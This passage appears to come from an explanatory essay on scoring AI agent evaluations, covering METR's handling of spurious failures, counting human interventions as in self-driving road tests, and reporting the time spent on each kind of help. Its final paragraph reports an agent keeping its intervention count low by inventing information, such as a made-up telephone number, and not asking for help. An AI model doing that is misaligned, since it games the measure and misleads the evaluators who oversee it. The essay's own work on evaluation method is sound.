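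METR's guidelines go further by calling for an explanation of every failed run in the final test, but they are more permissive about spurious failures, which an evaluator may count as successes without rerunning the task. That is reasonable when the aim is to avoid underestimating a dangerous model. In the 40-task example, however, it could have added nine passes for the runs with obstacles, when only six of them passed once the obstacles were removed. That would have raised the assisted score from 60% to 67.5%.

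NAAIMES's definition of automated evaluation covers only the scoring, so readers can't tell from the word "automated" in a report whether anyone helped the agent during the test.

This record-keeping takes time, and METR describes finding and correcting failures as labour-intensive. An evaluator with thousands of runs could report a strict score for all of them, then remove obstacles in a random sample of the failed runs. If a tenth of the sampled runs then passed, the evaluator could estimate how much obstacles had lowered the overall score.

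### Counting interventions instead of banning them

Developers of self-driving cars have long run road tests in which a safety driver may take over at any time. In many of these tests, the company records the number of takeovers and the distance travelled. A takeover does not invalidate the journey. Over many journeys, the distance between takeovers shows how much supervision the car needs.

Evaluators can do the same with agents, as Kapoor and colleagues did in the App Store test. An agent that needed one click in ten days and an agent that needed a hint every hour would both fail a test that allowed no help, but counting the interventions would show how different they are. Allowing help also keeps one login dialog from ruining an expensive run.

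But a simple count gives equal weight to a two-second click and the key idea of a proof. In the 40-task example, suppose people spent 36 minutes removing the nine obstacles and 150 minutes giving the ten hints. Each additional pass then took six minutes of human time from removing obstacles, but about 38 from giving hints. The total of 19 interventions doesn't show this difference, so evaluators should report the number and the time for each kind of help.

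Intervention counts also depend on how readily people step in and how hard the task is. A nervous safety driver takes over more often than a relaxed one, and a car on an empty motorway needs fewer takeovers than one in a city centre. To compare two agents, evaluators need to use the same tasks and agree in advance when to intervene, for example only if the agent asks for help or makes no progress for 30 minutes.

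Even with such a rule, an agent can keep its count low by making things up instead of asking. Kapoor and colleagues attribute two errors to the agent in the App Store test, and one of them, an invented telephone number, added nothing to the count.
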